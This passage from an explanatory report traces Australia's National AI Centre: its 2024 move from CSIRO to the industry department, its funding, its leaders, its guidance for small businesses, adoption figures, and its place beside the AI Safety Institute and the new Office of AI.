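There is slightly more evidence on the Action Plan's other hope, a strong and connected ecosystem, but it is not very encouraging. In 2023 Hajkowicz and his colleagues interviewed 28 people from companies, universities and government agencies. They found a perception that the sector lacked strong leadership and connection, and that universities and companies sometimes duplicated each other's work, which was roughly what the Centre was meant to fix. The researchers thought the problem probably reflected how young the sector was, and some interviewees saw the Centre and its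 Network as part of the solution. Twenty-eight interviews are too few to settle the matter, but the report was for CSIRO's own Centre, so CSIRO had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

### A late return to specialisation

In the same interviews, businesses thought that the national approach to AI was too broad, and that the ambition to be a global leader might be misplaced for a country of Australia's size. They preferred to concentrate on fields where Australia had an advantage, such as mining and agriculture, which had also been the roadmap's main argument.

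Hajkowicz, who had also led the roadmap, now looked for such fields more systematically. He and his colleagues compared Australia's rate of AI publishing with the global rate in 333 research fields and found 31 in which Australia was clearly ahead. Australian researchers published on AI at 4.8 times the global rate in livestock production, 3.8 times in medical laboratory technology and 3.2 times in horticulture. Unlike the roadmap's tests, this method has published scores and a cut-off, so other researchers can check it. But it measures research papers, and the report's patent figures suggest that Australian research often doesn't become a product.

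The five fields that CSIRO promoted to the press were livestock production, medical technology, horticulture, optometry and dermatology. All five fit within two of the roadmap's three specialisations, health and natural resources. On the list of 31, perhaps only automotive engineering fits the third, cities and infrastructure. The 2023 report doesn't cite the roadmap, so the overlap may come more from Australia's long-standing research strengths and the two documents' shared lead author than from any decision by the Centre to carry out the 2019 recommendations.

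## Why did the Centre move to the industry department, and what has it become?

The Albanese government moved the National AI Centre from CSIRO to the industry department on 1 July 2024, mainly to bring the Centre's work with businesses closer to AI policy. The Centre is still there, and Lee Hickin, a former Microsoft executive, has led it since 2025. The Centre publishes guidance on using AI, mostly for small businesses and not-for-profits, and tracks how many businesses adopt AI. Newer bodies test AI models and design AI laws.

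### The May 2024 Budget

The move was part of a Budget measure called Supporting Safe and Responsible AI, worth $39.9 million over five years. In its Budget papers, the Australian Government set aside $21.6 million over four years for a "reshaped" Centre and an AI advisory body, both inside the industry department. Another $15.7 million was for policy work, including reviews of health, consumer and copyright law, and $2.6 million was for addressing national security risks.

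Much of this total was not new money. The industry and home affairs departments had to cover part of the cost from their existing budgets. The yearly payments for all agencies add up to only about $15.7 million (the match with the policy item is a coincidence), of which $11.5 million is for the industry department. The table has no line for CSIRO, so it doesn't show whether any of the Centre's earlier funding moved with it.

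It is hard to say how much funding the Centre gained. The $21.6 million averages $5.4 million a year, more than double the $2.5 million or less that the Centre probably received each year under the Action Plan, but it also covered the advisory body. The May 2023 Budget had also already extended the Centre's funding by an unknown amount.

### The government's reasons

The clearest official explanation for the move is an item in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Budget 2024-25*. The department wanted to integrate AI expertise "across AI policy development, programs and outreach" and make the Centre the government's "flagship organisation for engaging with industry". It did not explain why the Centre couldn't do this from CSIRO.

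The Centre probably moved because it had apparently begun helping to write government policy as well as promoting good practice. Writing policy is more naturally a department's job than a research agency's, especially as the Centre did no research itself. AAP's *Budget reveals plans to generate AI rules, restrictions* notes that the government had appointed 12 experts to advise on AI earlier in 2024. Their main subject was mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses. That September the government released its proposed guardrails and a voluntary safety standard for businesses. Ed Husic, the minister, later praised the Centre's team for helping to develop "Australia's first set of AI safety standards".

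Industry groups complained about the amount of money, not the move. In Information Age's *Profound disappointment over budget's AI funding*, the Australian Information Industry Association called the package "negligible" compared with other governments' spending. The Australian Computer Society, which publishes Information Age, welcomed the funding but wanted more. DIGI, which represents large technology firms including Google and Microsoft, simply welcomed it.

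Husic replied that existing funding was available to local firms willing to "step up", according to InnovationAus' *Husic defends govt's track record on AI investment*. The article compares Australia with Canada, a similar-sized economy that had invested $2.7 billion in AI.

### What moved and what stayed

CSIRO's *The National AI Centre has moved* gives the date of the transfer and a new email address, but doesn't list staff or programs. The Responsible AI Network and the series of reports on Australia's AI companies moved with the Centre, which was still running the network that November. The scholarships for AI graduates, which had close ties to the Centre, stayed with CSIRO. It is unclear what happened to the partnership with Google, but the Centre's current descriptions of itself don't mention any paying partners.

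The transfer put the Centre more directly under the minister, because CSIRO is a statutory authority with its own board, while a department works for its minister. In practice, the Centre probably lost only a moderate amount of independence, since it had always relied on federal money and supplied internal reports to the department.

The bigger risk is that the Centre will be less free to speak publicly. CSIRO's researchers could publish criticism of leadership in the AI sector, as they did in their 2023 report for the Centre. A unit of the department can give the minister the same criticism privately, but publishing it would be more awkward. Tim Ayres, who succeeded Husic, defended a similar arrangement for the new AI Safety Institute by saying that he trusted his department to give him "frank and fearless advice". The department may well do so, but his defence doesn't address what the public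 would be told.

Access to researchers seems to have suffered less. The researchers Bratanova and Hajkowicz worked on both the 2023 report and the Centre's 2025 edition. The Centre no longer has CSIRO's scientists as colleagues, but it can still commission research.

### From Stela Solar to Lee Hickin

Stela Solar, the first director, left on 15 November 2024, four and a half months after the transfer. How's *Gig guide* gives no reason for her departure. Her record included AI Sprint, a three-month competition that helped start-ups build prototypes they could demonstrate. She wrote on LinkedIn that the Centre's efforts had "reached millions of Australians and thousands of businesses", but the article gives no figures to support the claim.

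Lee Hickin's appointment to run the National AI Centre became public in early 2025, while Husic was still the minister. Hickin had spent 18 years at Microsoft over two periods, according to iTnews' *"Reshaped" National AI Centre to be run by ex-Microsoft Australia CTO*. He was chief technology officer for Microsoft Australia from 2018 to 2023 and then led its work on AI technology and policy in Asia. Husic said Hickin's understanding of AI in industry and his work with governments on AI policy made him an ideal fit.

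Both directors came from the same large AI vendor, but Hickin had more policy experience. The National AI Centre lists his roles as a board member of Singapore's AI Verify and a founding member of the New South Wales AI Assurance Committee. That background suited a Centre that now worked alongside the people writing AI policy.

Hickin still leads the Centre as executive director. The Senate Economics Legislation Committee (2026) listed him as a witness on 2 June 2026, along with his deputy, Brett Szmajda.

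### Guidance for small organisations

The Centre's main publication since the move is *Guidance for AI Adoption*, released on 21 October 2025. It sets out six essential practices for using AI responsibly and includes editable AI policy templates for businesses. The Centre worked with business.gov.au, the government's website for businesses, to make its material simple enough for very small firms.

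A second guide, *Being clear about AI-generated content*, explains how businesses can tell people that they have used AI to create or change content. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025) describes three methods: a visible label, a watermark embedded in the content, and information in the file's metadata. The guide helps businesses choose how much transparency each use needs. It is voluntary, so it is unlikely to do much to stop people who want to pass off AI-generated content as genuine.

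The Centre is also working with Infoxchange, a technology organisation for not-for-profits, on templates, training and advice for that sector. Infoxchange's platform had helped more than 20,000 not-for-profits with digital technology and AI by late 2025, but the Centre is only one of several partners and can't take credit for most of that. The Centre also hosts National AI Week, during which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) announced the AI Safety Institute.

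In May 2026 the Centre launched AI.gov.au, a website that collects guidance, tools and case studies from across government (GovTech Review, *National AI Centre launches online portal aimed at SMEs*, 2026). Lab Online's *AI.gov.au launches to help safe and responsible AI use* describes it as a "front door for AI". The website roughly matches the front door that the Action Plan promised small businesses five years earlier.

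Small and medium businesses can also get more direct help through the AI Adopt program, which the National AI Plan brought into the Centre's remit. The program's centres offer consultations, training and tools, which partly makes up for the Capability Centres that never opened.

### How many businesses use AI?

In its early years the Centre had no regular measure of how many businesses use AI, but its AI Adoption Tracker now provides one. The National AI Plan cites the tracker when it states that over a third of small and medium businesses had adopted AI in 2025. In April 2026 the Australian Government (2026) put the share at 40%.

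The plan reports that 29% of regional organisations were adopting AI, compared with 40% in metropolitan areas, and that 26% of regional businesses were unaware of the opportunities.

These figures suggest that adoption rose, but they don't measure how much businesses gained from it or how much the Centre contributed. Neither government document defines adoption, so a shop that uses a chatbot to write advertisements might count the same as a factory that has rebuilt its production line around AI.

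The Centre's 2025 report on the AI industry counts more than 1,500 AI companies, nearly three times the 544 in the 2023 edition. A broader definition probably explains at least part of the increase, because the 2023 edition excluded about two thirds of the companies considered. The 2025 report also puts Australia's share of the world's AI research publications at 1.9%, up from 1.6%, and private investment in Australian AI firms at $700 million in 2024.

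The industry department plans to use both the tracker and the industry reports to measure progress under the National AI Plan, so the Centre is helping to judge a plan it also helps to deliver. The department also listed the Australian Bureau of Statistics as a possible source, which would be a useful check.

### The advisory body that never met

The other half of the $21.6 million item, an advisory body, did not go ahead. The body was meant to give the government independent advice from industry, universities and civil society, and to build on the work of the temporary expert group. The department told Senator Jane Hume that appointments "will not proceed", according to Startup Daily's *Albanese government scraps AI advisory board plan* (2025). The department would instead rely on existing mechanisms, targeted consultations and the AI Safety Institute.

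A spokesperson for Ayres said a "more dynamic and responsible approach" had superseded the proposal. Alex Hawke, the Coalition's industry spokesman, called the decision "a kick in the teeth" for business. Senator David Pocock, an independent, accused the government of repeating "industry lines" and urged ministers to listen more to independent researchers and civil society.

Pocock's criticism is also relevant to the Centre. The government had moved this source of advice from CSIRO, a research agency, to the industry department, then dropped the body that would have given outsiders a permanent role. Ministers can still consult outsiders, but they choose whom to ask and when.

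It is unclear what happened to the advisory body's share of the money. The National AI Plan still includes the full $39.9 million from 2024 in its total of more than $460 million in existing AI funding, and describes it as money to strengthen the AI ecosystem, including by expanding the Centre.

### The Centre in the National AI Plan

The National AI Plan, which the government released on 2 December 2025, calls the Centre the "lead body supporting industry to unlock the economic benefits of AI". This role is narrower than its original task of coordinating Australian AI expertise. Most of the Centre's duties in the plan involve guidance, training and adoption.

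The plan relied on existing laws instead of new AI legislation, and the government did not go ahead with the mandatory guardrails. This made the Centre's voluntary guidance more important, because businesses had few other sources on what the government considered responsible use.

The plan does not cite the 2019 roadmap or mention its list of AI specialisations. It says Australia's competitive edge is in targeted products for sectors such as healthcare, agriculture, resources and advanced manufacturing. The first three fit within the roadmap's fields, but the plan doesn't explain how the sectors were chosen. The roadmap's lead author, Hajkowicz, co-wrote the Centre's 2025 report, which the plan cites repeatedly. Andrew Charlton, one of the two ministers who signed the plan's foreword, was almost certainly another of the roadmap's authors.

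### The AI Safety Institute

The AI Safety Institute is in the same department as the Centre but does more technical work. It tests new AI models, monitors harms and helps regulators respond to them. The Institute's *About us* page says the Centre turns the Institute's findings into practical guidance for businesses and the public. CSIRO is one of the Institute's technical partners, so it still has a role in the government's AI work, though it no longer hosts the Centre.

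The Institute's funding is small by international standards. According to Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget*, it has $29.9 million over four years, compared with $120 million a year for the British institute and $50 million over five years for the Canadian one.

Still, the Institute has more secure funding than the Centre. The government has promised it an ongoing $7.9 million a year from 2029–30. The Centre's funding from the 2024 Budget measure will run out in mid-2028 unless the government extends it.

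### The Office of AI

On 15 July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese set up an Office of AI in his department. He promised that Australia would be the first country to govern AI through a single national framework, according to Computer Weekly's *Australia launches Office of AI to drive world-first national framework*.

The Office coordinates work on a new AI standard, which the government intends to put into law. The standard will include copyright protections for Australian creators and mandatory energy and water requirements for large AI data centres, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*. In September 2026 the department asked the public for feedback on AI training and large data centres.

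There is no sign that the Office has changed the Centre's role or location. The Office's page says it works closely with the industry department but does not mention the Centre. After the Office opened, the Centre's *About us* page still described it as part of the industry department and the lead body for helping industry benefit from AI. The Australian Government Directory gives the same role and lists the Centre's main audiences as small and medium businesses, not-for-profits, social enterprises and First Nations businesses. None of these pages announces a change in the Centre's funding, but they say very little about money.

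The Office may matter more for the original reason for the move, which was to connect the Centre's work with AI policy. The government brought the Centre into the industry department in 2024, but two years later the Prime Minister's department took over coordinating the most important new AI rules. The Centre is still closer to policy than it was at CSIRO, but it will probably spend more time explaining the new rules to businesses than helping to design them.
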